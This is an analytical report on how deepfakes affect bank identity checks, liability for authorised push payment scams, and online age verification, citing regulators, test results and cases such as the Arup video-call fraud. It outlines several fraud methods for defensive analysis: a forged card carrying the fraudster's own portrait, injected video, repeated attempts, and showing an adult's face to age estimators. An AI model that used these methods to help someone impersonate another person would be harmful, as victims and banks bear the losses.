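Investigators can follow criminal money more easily if they know who owns each account. A federal rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, therefore requires American banks to identify their customers. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, which for an American is a taxpayer number. It must then verify the customer's identity "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", so the customer may be able to use the account before the bank has finished checking.

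The bank can verify her identity from documents, usually an unexpired government identity card with a photograph. It can use other methods, such as comparing her details with a credit bureau's records or checking references with another bank. Its written procedures must cover customers who never appear in person. They must also set out when the bank will refuse or close an account because it cannot verify the customer's identity, and when it will report her to the government.

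The rule requires only that a bank's procedures give it a "reasonable belief" that its customers are who they claim to be. A bank that follows sound procedures and is still fooled has not necessarily broken the rule, so the duty is already partly process-based. The wording also lets the standard rise without an amendment. Relying on a photograph of a driver's license may have been reasonable when forging a convincing one took skill, but it may no longer be.

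In June 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking regulators proposed a similar customer identification rule for companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) was open for comment until 21 August.

### From the counter to the camera

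In a branch, an employee could tilt a customer's ID card to see its hologram and compare the photograph with the customer's face. For customers who applied from home, banks often relied on credit records or on questions that only the right person should have been able to answer, but criminals with stolen data could answer them too. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now forbids identity services that follow it from using such questions to verify people.

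Many banks now check identity through the customer's phone camera instead. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) divides this check into three parts: validating the identity document, matching a selfie to it, and testing whether a live person is present.

The customer first photographs her license. Software examines its layout and security features and compares the data in the barcode with the printed text. The bank may also send her name and license number to a service that can check them against the motor vehicle department's records. If she uses a passport with a chip, her phone can read the details and portrait that the government stored on the chip.

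She then takes a selfie, and software compares it with the portrait on the document. A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a person who is there at that moment. In an active check, she has to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive check uses only the selfie. The bank combines the results with other signals, such as whether the same phone has opened several accounts, then accepts her, rejects her or refers her to an employee.

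### Two ways to impersonate a customer

A criminal who has stolen a woman's genuine license needs a selfie that shows her face, and he can generate one from photographs she has posted online. The face match will probably succeed, because the software only compares two pictures and both show her. The liveness check is then the main obstacle.

He can instead forge a card with her name and license number but his own portrait. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a study by the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes a similar method. In one country, criminals combined victims' and suspects' information into "hybrid" identities, which they used to open accounts and get past facial recognition.

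The records search succeeds because the woman's details on the forged card are real. The selfie matches because the portrait is his, and he passes the liveness check because he is a live person looking at his phone. He only has to get a fake picture of a card past the document check.

The best defence is a portrait that comes from the issuer. An impostor can use a generator to change the picture on a card, but not the portrait in a passport chip or in the motor vehicle department's files, which would still show the victim. A service that only confirms the victim's name and number would not catch the impostor.

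A trusted portrait also helps detect a generated selfie. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, built a detector that looks for small changes in a person's apparent identity from one moment of a video to the next. It became significantly more accurate when they also compared the video with a registered image of the customer. But they assumed that the registered image was genuine, which is not true if it comes from a forged card.

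### Injection attacks

In a presentation attack, a criminal holds a printed photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera. Liveness software can look for the physical traces that paper and screens leave in the picture, such as a flat surface or glare.

In an injection attack, a fraudster feeds fabricated images into the system in place of the camera's output, with nothing in front of the lens. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) explains that injected pictures of identity documents may show no sign of paper, printing or a camera sensor, so detectors have to look for inconsistencies in the content instead.

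A liveness check still makes injection harder, because the fabricated video has to behave like a live person. NIST considers such checks useful but insufficient. As generators improve, establishing where the video came from becomes more important. A bank's app can look for signs that software is imitating a camera or a phone. It can also use the phone's motion sensors, because a hand-held phone moves slightly during a selfie. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) tests this idea, though only against controlled simulations of attacks.

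### What officials have seen

In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that were probably AI-generated and used them to launder the proceeds of scams, check fraud and loan fraud. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked the original application documents. FinCEN noted that a reverse image search may reveal that a customer's portrait comes from an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

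It recommended live audio or video checks, while accepting that criminals might be able to generate the responses. It also told banks to be wary of applicants who report repeated technical glitches during such a check or ask to switch to another method.

In another case from the study FATF approved in October 2025, fraudsters broadcast fake news reports about a company's share offering, moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency, and used deepfakes to pass the identity checks on their digital wallets (FATF, 2025).

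These accounts are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show how often it works. Broader official figures are of little help. *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, quotes NIST as reporting that FinCEN linked $212 billion to identity-related suspicious activity in 2021 and as much as $394 billion by 2023. These figures cover every kind of suspected identity abuse, and the 2021 figure shows that impostors were already very active before convincing generators became widely available. FATF (2026) reports that scam cases in Singapore rose 61% in two years, but most scams don't depend on fooling a bank's identity check.

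### How well the checks work

The US Department of Homeland Security has run the most informative independent tests. In an earlier round, it withheld the error rates for document checks to avoid helping fraudsters, although an official called the rates "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

In the 2025 round, the department tested seven document-checking systems on genuine licenses from Maryland and California and on fakes from its investigators' laboratory. Five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine cards. One accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards but accepted over 10% of fakes, so it accepted fakes at more than three times the rate of genuine cards. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results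 suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met the minimum standard on both kinds of error.

Face matching worked better, and 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the typical system wrongly matched two people 11 times as often when they were demographically similar. A criminal with several stolen identities can therefore choose one from a person demographically similar to him.

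The liveness results varied widely. Only one of 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, taking about 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. These figures, from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, cover fakes presented to a camera, so they don't show how well the systems resist injection.

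The risk these error rates imply also depends on how the criminal attacks. Under NIST's standard, a document checker may accept up to 10% of fakes, and a liveness check must let through less than 7% of attacks. If the two worked independently at those limits, a criminal who had to beat both would succeed about 0.7% of the time. If he puts his own face on a forged card, he passes the liveness check as a real, live person, so he only has to beat the document check and succeeds 10% of the time.

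### Why most flags are wrong

If few applicants are impostors, most of the people a detector flags will be honest, even if it is far more accurate than the viewers in the *DF26* study. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 (0.5%) are fabricated. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
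| Fabricated applications | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Honest applications | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only about one in five people flagged is an impostor. If impostors were ten times rarer, it would be about one in 43. NIST's limits for document checks allow a detector to accept up to 10% of fake documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. With 99,500 honest people and 500 impostors, a detector at those limits would flag 9,950 honest people and 450 impostors and let 50 impostors through.

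The bank could follow each flag with a second check. At ten minutes each, the 2,465 reviews in the table would take about 410 hours, which a large bank could manage. But the second check must use different evidence. An employee who looks at the same selfie may do no better than the software, whereas a call to a phone number that the customer's employer confirms could establish the customer's identity.

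The number of missed fakes can also rise above 25, because a criminal can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, he has a better than even chance of opening at least one account after 14 attempts. Banks can look for repeated attempts from the same device or compare each applicant's face with those of existing customers. The face search may catch a criminal on his second application if he puts his own portrait on the forged cards, but it will not catch one who generates a new face each time.

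### Standards for remote checks

The 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines sets detailed requirements for dealing with injected and forged media. The guidelines govern identity services for federal agencies. Private banks do not have to follow them, but a bank that did could more easily argue that its belief in a customer's identity was reasonable.

An identity service must use technical controls to increase confidence that its images come from a genuine sensor, analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and send data only over authenticated, protected channels. It must also test automated image analysis on forged and genuine media, record the share of fakes it misses, and give those results to its clients on request. When an employee interviews an applicant by video, the service must include unpredictable requests in the interview, such as asking her to pass an object in front of her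 face.

Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how the Kantara Initiative, a certification body, has turned these requirements into items an assessor can check. An assessor could then confirm that a service ran its tests and disclosed the results. But NIST sets maximum error rates only for document and liveness checks, not for forged-media detectors, so a service could comply with a poor detector. The service also has to test its detector only against "available attack artifacts", and detectors trained on older fakes can do badly on newer ones.

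The European standard ETSI TS 119 461 covers identity checks for trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, it requires independent testing of injection defences under a second European standard, CEN/TS 18099, which defines injection methods and also includes tests with genuine users. Independent testing makes it harder for a company to choose only the attacks it can stop, though the laboratory still has to keep up with new ones.

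If nobody could tell generated faces from real ones, the duty to look for signs of forgery would fail. Controls on the device could still help because they check where a video came from. If the bank can confirm that a real camera took the selfie, the criminal has to put something physical in front of that camera, such as a mask or a screen, which liveness software can look for. NIST recommends but does not require the strongest version of these controls, in which the service authenticates the sensor or the device itself.

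NIST accepts some financial accounts as basic evidence of identity because banks have to identify their customers. If a bank mistakenly opens an account for an impostor, he could therefore also use it to support an application to another service.

### Checking a signature instead of a picture

A government can digitally sign the information on an identity document so that a bank doesn't have to judge whether the document looks genuine. A motor vehicle department, for example, keeps a secret number called a private key and uses it to calculate a signature from the contents of each license. Anyone with the department's public key can check that the signature matches those contents. If a forger changes one letter of the name or replaces the portrait, the signature no longer matches, and he can't calculate a new one without the private key, however good his image generator is.

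A passport chip holds digitally signed details and a digitally signed portrait, so a criminal cannot put his own face on somebody else's document without breaking the signature. But the bank still has to compare the portrait with a selfie, so a thief with a genuine passport can try to inject a video of its owner in place of the selfie.

Mobile driver's licenses can remove that step. FinCEN (2026) and the banking regulators use the term "verifiable digital credential" for information that the issuer has signed and tied to a device, and that the user unlocks with a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a face scan. The device has its own private key, which it uses to sign a random number sent by the bank. Another phone with a copy of the license could not do this because it would not have the key.

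The bank then knows that the government vouched for the details and that someone who can unlock the phone is taking part. It doesn't have to look at a face, so this check would still work if nobody could tell real faces from generated ones.

In September 2026 the regulators confirmed that banks may, but need not, accept mobile licenses and other government-issued digital credentials, including from customers who apply online. The credential must be unexpired, show nationality or residence, and carry a photograph or similar safeguard. If a private company issued the credential, the bank must make sure that the company checks identity as carefully as the bank would.

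A 2024 European Union regulation gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that stores signed credentials and shows them to public and private services. Banks will later have to accept the wallet where the law requires strong customer authentication.

### Enrolment, theft and exclusion

A signature is only as reliable as the identity check that came before it. If a government issues mobile licenses to people who prove their identity with a selfie, an impostor can fake the selfie, and every bank that trusts the license will accept him. NIST gives its highest grade of evidence only to documents whose issuer confirmed the person's physical existence in an attended process. Governments can meet that condition fairly easily for people who already visit an office for a license or passport.

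A thief or relative who has someone's phone and knows its PIN can use the credential until someone cancels it. A scammer may also persuade the owner to unlock the phone herself. In these cases the cryptography works correctly, but the bank is wrong about who is applying. A stronger credential also doesn't stop someone from opening an account in her own name and selling it to a money launderer.

Some people have no suitable phone or document. The American bank rule requires procedures for customers who cannot show photo identification, and the EU regulation forbids services from disadvantaging people who choose not to use the wallet. Banks therefore have to offer another way to prove identity, and criminals will use it if it is easier to fool. NIST says every option should give comparable assurance overall. It recommends having specially trained staff, called trusted referees, handle difficult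 cases, and letting people vouch for an applicant after proving their own identity. This takes more work than checking a selfie, but it is better than turning away a homeless applicant or accepting everyone who claims to have lost their papers.

Signed credentials could also improve privacy, since an app can share only the details a service needs. The benefit is smaller at a bank, which must collect a customer's name, birth date, address and identification number. But the American rule requires the bank to keep only a description of any document it relied on, so it could check a signature without storing a picture of the card or a video of the customer's face. Deleting ordinary photographs would make it harder to find fakes later, and banks caught many of the fakes FinCEN described in 2024 by reviewing stored pictures. Credentials can also expose people to tracking if the issuer learns each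 time someone uses one, or if companies can match a fixed signature across services. Designers can avoid the first problem by letting the bank verify the signature without contacting the issuer, and reduce the second by giving the phone a supply of credentials with different signatures.

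## Who pays when a deepfake persuades someone to send money

A bank can identify its customer correctly and still carry out a payment that a criminal tricked her into making. If he steals her password and empties her account, the bank usually has to refund her. But if he clones her son's voice, says the son has been arrested and persuades her to send the money herself, she has traditionally borne the loss.

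### Authorised and unauthorised payments

British and EU payment law protects customers much more strongly when they did not authorise a payment. The European Commission's 2023 draft of new payment rules, reproduced in a European Parliament (2024) list of amendments, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer "has given its permission" for it. In practice, the bank looks for a passcode, a fingerprint or a tap on the right phone.

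The protection for unauthorised payments is generous. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and he used them to transfer about €700. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU summarises its ruling that a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities why. It can try to recover the money later, but it has to prove gross negligence.

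If the buyer had instead talked her into sending the €700 herself, she would have authorised the payment and lost that protection. The distinction made sense as long as permission was good evidence that a customer meant to pay the person who received the money. A customer fooled by a cloned voice still gives permission, but it is no longer good evidence of whom she meant to pay. Even a perfect identity check by the bank would not stop the criminal, because he uses the cloned voice to deceive the customer, not the bank.

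Fraudsters tricked people into sending money long before AI, but a customer who doubted an email from her son could phone him or ask to see his face. Now fraudsters can fake his voice and face too.

### The Arup case

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, and the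 police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press (2024)).

According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, the police believe that the fraudsters built the meeting from public video clips and recordings of the finance chief's voice. They had recorded it in advance, so nobody on the screen could respond to the victim. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. An unexpected question might have exposed them. The police now advise people to ask a caller to turn his head or answer a question only the real person could answer. Better software may pass those tests, but calling the finance chief back on a known number would work however good the fake was.

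The government said the employee "gave authorisation" for the transfers, and Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The bank had therefore received genuine instructions from its customer, and under the usual rule Arup bears the loss unless the police recover the money.

Hong Kong police had recorded only three deepfake fraud cases by the end of May 2024, but impersonating an executive remains lucrative. *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reports that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated his company's chairman on WhatsApp.

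### The British refund rule

British regulators call a payment like Arup's authorised push payment (APP) fraud. UK consumers lost £460 million to it in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code and returned 68% of their customers' losses that year, compared with 17% at most other firms. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, gives these figures and the main terms of the compulsory rule that replaced the code on 7 October 2024.

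The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between UK accounts through Faster Payments, a near-instant transfer system, or CHAPS, which handles large transfers. The sending bank must normally refund the customer within five business days and can then recover half from the firm that received the money. The bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund. The compulsory refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, a limit that regulators cut from £415,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers.

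Suppose a woman sends £3,000 to a stranger's account after hearing her son's cloned voice. She can be reimbursed without anyone deciding whether the voice was real. If her bank makes no deduction, she gets £3,000 back, and her bank and the firm that received the money each pay £1,500. If she had sent £100,000, the two firms would have to pay £42,500 each and she could lose the remaining £15,000.

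The bank can refuse to reimburse her if she was grossly negligent. She is expected to heed specific warnings, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank cannot use this exception, or deduct the £100, if a vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. The bank can also refuse if she invented the scam, which banks call first-party fraud. The rule excludes ordinary disputes with sellers, payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

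A British company of Arup's size would get nothing, because it is not a consumer or a very small business. Paying into foreign accounts would also exclude it, although Arup's Hong Kong office paid into local ones. Even without those limits, £85,000 would cover about 0.4% of the £20 million loss that Dezeen reports.

### Refunds since 2024

Between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were in scope (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable cases, and closed 82% of claims within five business days.

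The 88% figure leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible, so it overstates a typical victim's chances. Frontier used a broader measure that includes many of those losses and found that refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. Payment Expert's *PSR data shows uneven APP fraud outcomes before reimbursement mandate* (2026) gives 60% for the part of 2024 before the rule. These measures differ in coverage, but on either comparison the improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the 88% figure.

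Refunds still depend on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 48% to 94% among firms that had followed the voluntary code and from 21% to 45% among the others. Some of the difference comes from inconsistent records or from customers who made more excluded payments, but firms also judge carelessness and vulnerability differently.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the year after the rule began. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that the most recent months would not look artificially low. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, it found that monthly losses fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

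The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and looked instead at which firms had improved. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms responding to their new liability would be expected to produce this pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year also tend to improve in the next. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. The rule probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much. If better AI tools would otherwise have increased fraud, as Frontier thinks likely, the rule's true effect could be larger than the measured one.

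UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objects that counting scams by payment date gives an incomplete picture. Its own figures, which count claims by the date firms closed them, show an increase in 2025. The two results are compatible because victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concerned older payments. But this delay also means the evaluation has little evidence on recent investment scams, which criminals have promoted in Hong Kong with deepfakes of celebrities and officials. Neither Frontier's headline figures nor the regulator's distinguish scams that used AI from those that didn't.

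Some of the fraud may also have moved to foreign accounts and cryptocurrency exchanges. Consumers' losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since early 2023 and Frontier's main figure already includes many of them.

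Displacement matters because the measured benefit is modest. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra controls and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. If late-reported scams fell at the same rate as the others, the gain is £18 million larger. If the rule caused the entire increase in foreign scams, the gain is £39 million smaller. With both assumptions, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks a net benefit is likely, because it expects fraud would have grown without the rule.

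### Narrower rules elsewhere

The woman who heard her son's cloned voice would be worse off under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation. It gives consumers a full refund if a fraudster impersonates their own bank through a channel that appears to belong to it, such as its phone number. This refund right does not cover scammers who pose as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser (The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026)). In 2024 the European Parliament wanted to cover impersonation of any other "relevant entity of a public or private nature" (Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024)), but the agreed text does not. To get the refund, the customer must notify the bank and the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or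 gross negligence.

She might instead recover the money from a payment firm. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), such a firm will be liable for a customer's losses if it lacks suitable anti-fraud mechanisms. PwC Legal (2026) notes that payment firms must monitor transactions on both the paying and the receiving side. But if her bank has good systems, she could still bear the loss.

The regulation also applies to companies outside banking. Telecoms companies must take steps to stop impersonation on their networks. If an online platform fails to remove fraudulent content after someone reports it, the platform will have to compensate a bank that has refunded a victim (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). The platform rule suits a deepfake advertisement that stays online for days, but it does little about a cloned voice on a live call, because the call is over before anyone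 can report it.

The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states approved it by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they cannot help anyone before autumn 2028.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments. Banks must, for example, block high-risk activity for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, and telecoms companies must filter text messages for malicious links. A bank that failed in its duties bears the whole loss. The telecoms company pays if only it failed, and the customer pays if neither did. The framework would not cover the woman's payment because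 she sent the money herself.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, can cover payments that customers make themselves, but it does not guarantee a refund. It requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and lets victims seek compensation from a firm that breached its duties. The government intended to apply it first to banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, but it applies to a sector only once a minister has designated that sector. Codes can add more specific duties.

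### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The economic case for shifting losses comes from accident law. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. A customer may face a convincing scam once in her life, but a bank processes millions of payments and can notice when she sends money to an account she has never paid before.

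Suppose a bank can hold a suspicious payment and phone the customer at a cost of £30, counting the trouble to honest customers. One in 50 such payments is a scam that would take £2,000, and the call always stops it. Each call prevents an average loss of £40, so it is worth making. If the bank bears the whole loss, it saves £40 per call and makes the call. If it bears half, it saves only £20, and if the customer bears the whole loss, it saves nothing. In both of those cases, the bank has no financial reason to call.

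Britain's equal split of reimbursement between the sending and receiving firms can therefore give each too little reason to act alone. But it does give the receiving firm some reason to act on signs of fraud that the sending firm cannot see, such as a new account that collects money from strangers and empties within minutes. Frontier found that the new incentive was clearest for receiving firms, which generally paid victims nothing before 2024.

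Another company may be able to stop the scam more cheaply than either firm. The regulator's 2024 research, which Frontier cites, traced 69% of cases and 30% of losses to online platforms, and another 12% of cases and 31% of losses to calls and texts. Online platforms and phone companies pay nothing under the British refund rule. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on the platforms fraudsters use, and its policy roadmap schedules a formal consultation on the rule for December.

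A common objection to refunds is that they will make customers less careful. Two findings are weak evidence against this. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to establish even when they suspect it. In a survey of over 1,500 adults, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant (FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*), but people may overstate their own vigilance. Consumers' low awareness of the rule is stronger evidence. Only 24% knew about it in January 2025, and the rest could not have become less careful because of it. Carelessness could still increase as awareness spreads.

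Customers can also lie about being deceived. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for first-party fraud, though some suspect more fraud than they can prove. Voice cloning makes it easier to lie in this way. A customer could send money to an accomplice and say she heard her daughter on the phone. Without a recording, the bank would have little to check except the accounts and her past behaviour.

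Honest customers face delays and blocked payments. As with identity checks, false alarms are hard to avoid, because only about one pound in 8,600 sent through Faster Payments goes to a scammer. Frontier found more friction, mostly on higher-risk payments, but no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. It did not estimate the cost of the delays. The regulator had earlier estimated it at £6 million to £25 million a year, which would offset much of the £17 million to £29 million net gain.

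Small payment firms are less able to absorb the costs. For most firms in Frontier's sample, annual refund costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. New firms may also have weaker controls, in which case their higher bills are partly the intended incentive to improve them. But if the bills drive out firms with sound controls, customers also lose the benefit of competition. Frontier found no clear evidence of this in the first year, but one year is too short to rule it out.

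### When nobody can be made to pay

Shifting liability works only if a solvent, identifiable party is involved in how the harm happens. British banks, unlike the scammers, meet that condition because they hold licences and capital, and the money has to pass through them. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so the industry funded most of the refunds.

The condition is harder to meet when money leaves the country, because a British regulator has little power to make a foreign bank pay half. If a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a scammer's private wallet, there may be no firm at the receiving end. Scammers therefore have a reason to prefer these routes. The sending bank could still bear the whole loss, but it would be paying for conduct at the other end that it can't see or control.

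A large company's bank should not have to bear the loss just because it is easy to identify and can usually pay. Arup could have prevented its loss at little expense by requiring a second employee to call head office before releasing an unusual payment. Excluding large companies from the refund rule gives them a reason to adopt this check, which is not available to a pensioner.

A refund also restores only the money. In a survey that Frontier cites, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, which can include shame and distress. A bank can reduce these effects only by stopping the payment.

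## Checking the age of people online

A website that has to keep children out needs to know only whether a visitor is old enough, which is much less than a bank needs to know. For years, most sites asked visitors to click a button confirming that they were old enough. Britain, Australia and many American states now require stronger evidence, which is often a selfie or a picture of an identity card. A teenager can fake either with the same tools that criminals use against banks.

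### What the law requires

Britain's Online Safety Act requires a service that publishes its own pornography to ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" it, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*. The word "normally" allows for the occasional child who gets through. Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online* says that these services include some generative AI tools and had to begin work on age checks immediately, while sites that host users' pornography had until July 2025. An AI service whose characters are all invented has no performers' ages to record, but it must still check its viewers' ages.

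The check must be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. *The Safety Net* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bristows, sets out Ofcom's four criteria. A method must be technically accurate in laboratory tests, robust in unexpected or real-world conditions, reliable (it gives similar results for similar inputs) and fair (it avoids bias). A pornography site must run the check before it shows anything explicit. It must also not encourage children to use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a visitor's traffic through another country so that she appears to be there.

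Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists methods that can qualify, including photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks. Ticking a box doesn't qualify, nor does paying with a debit card, since children can also hold one. But Ofcom doesn't set a pass mark. After Ofcom and Britain's privacy regulator issued a joint statement on the subject in March 2026, PC Gamer complained in *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* that companies still couldn't tell how anyone would assess the criteria.

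Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Children may still watch videos without logging in. The Australian Government's *Clear guidance for industry ahead of social media minimum age laws* makes platforms responsible for compliance and says they should combine several checks and act against attempts to get around them. The regulator, eSafety, does not prescribe a method or a minimum accuracy, according to the American Enterprise Institute's article *Identifying under 16s for social media management the Australian way*.

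American states can require age checks on pornography sites under the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas had ordered sites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, accepted that this burdened adults, who have a right to see such material, but considered the burden incidental to the state's power to keep it from children. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law can survive even if a less restrictive one would work. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, the test under which the Free Speech Coalition had won its case about performers' records.

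### Four ways to check an age

A visitor can photograph an identity document and take a selfie to compare with its photo, as she would for a bank. The document shows the site or its contractor her exact date of birth, but also her name.

Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. Software trained on the faces of people whose ages are known estimates the user's age without identifying them, and the site compares the estimate with a threshold.

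A platform can also infer age from an account's activity, such as birthday messages, friends' ages, or a pattern of use that follows the school day. A generated face doesn't help a child get past this check, because the software doesn't analyze faces. But inference takes time, and eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the law's first three months, found that some platforms' models took months to flag a child with confidence.

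Finally, a company or public body that already knows the visitor's age can send the site a token, a signed message stating only that the visitor is over a certain age. Apple offers a similar signal that gives an app the age range associated with a device. Some platforms in Australia use this signal alongside the age people give when they sign up.

### How accurate is a guess from a face?

Researchers usually measure age estimation systems by their mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. In 2014 NIST reported an error of 4.3 years for the most accurate algorithm it tested. By 2024 the best algorithm had an error of about 2.75 years on several kinds of photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

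Suppose a system's age estimates follow a normal curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. Its estimates are then off by about 2.8 years on average, close to that 2024 result. A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the system overestimates her age by at least two years, or 0.57 standard deviations, which happens about 28% of the time. The same calculation gives the share who pass at other ages.

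| True age | Pass a threshold of 18 | Pass a threshold of 25 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 72% | 8% |
| 25 | 98% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Raising the threshold to 25 stops nearly all the 16-year-olds, but it also refuses 92% of 20-year-olds. Sites that do this usually offer a second check to anyone who fails, so most young adults end up showing a document. British shops use a similar rule, called Challenge 25, when they sell alcohol.

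NIST tests this arrangement too. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% (give or take one percentage point) of under-age people at a threshold of 25. This rate is above the 0.5% in the table, so large overestimates may be more common than a normal curve predicts.

Early results from a trial commissioned by the Australian government support the same conclusion. News Sniffer's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*, an archived news report from June 2025, says that face scans estimated age to within 18 months 85% of the time. If the errors followed a normal curve, the standard deviation would be about one year, and the software would almost never be wrong by five years. Yet some of the software estimated that teenagers were in their twenties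 or thirties. A site that relies on the average error will therefore underestimate how many children pass its age check.

The trial also found that age estimation works well for people far from the age limit and badly for those near it. A platform could set a higher threshold and ask anyone who appears younger than that for a document, but this is awkward when the limit is 16, because many 16-year-olds have no driver's license or credit card. Australian law also forbids platforms from requiring government identification without offering a reasonable alternative.

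Repeated attempts make the problem worse. With a threshold of 16 and the errors in the example, a 14-year-old passes 28% of the time. If attempts were independent, she would have an 81% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Real attempts are not independent, because software tends to make the same mistake about the same face, but she can change the lighting, her expression or her make-up. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five.

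### When the face is not the user's

These calculations assume that the user shows the camera her own face. If a 14-year-old shows it the face of a 40-year-old, she will pass a threshold of 25 more than 99.9% of the time in the example, and no usable threshold would stop her. More accurate software would help her, because it would more reliably classify the face as an adult's.

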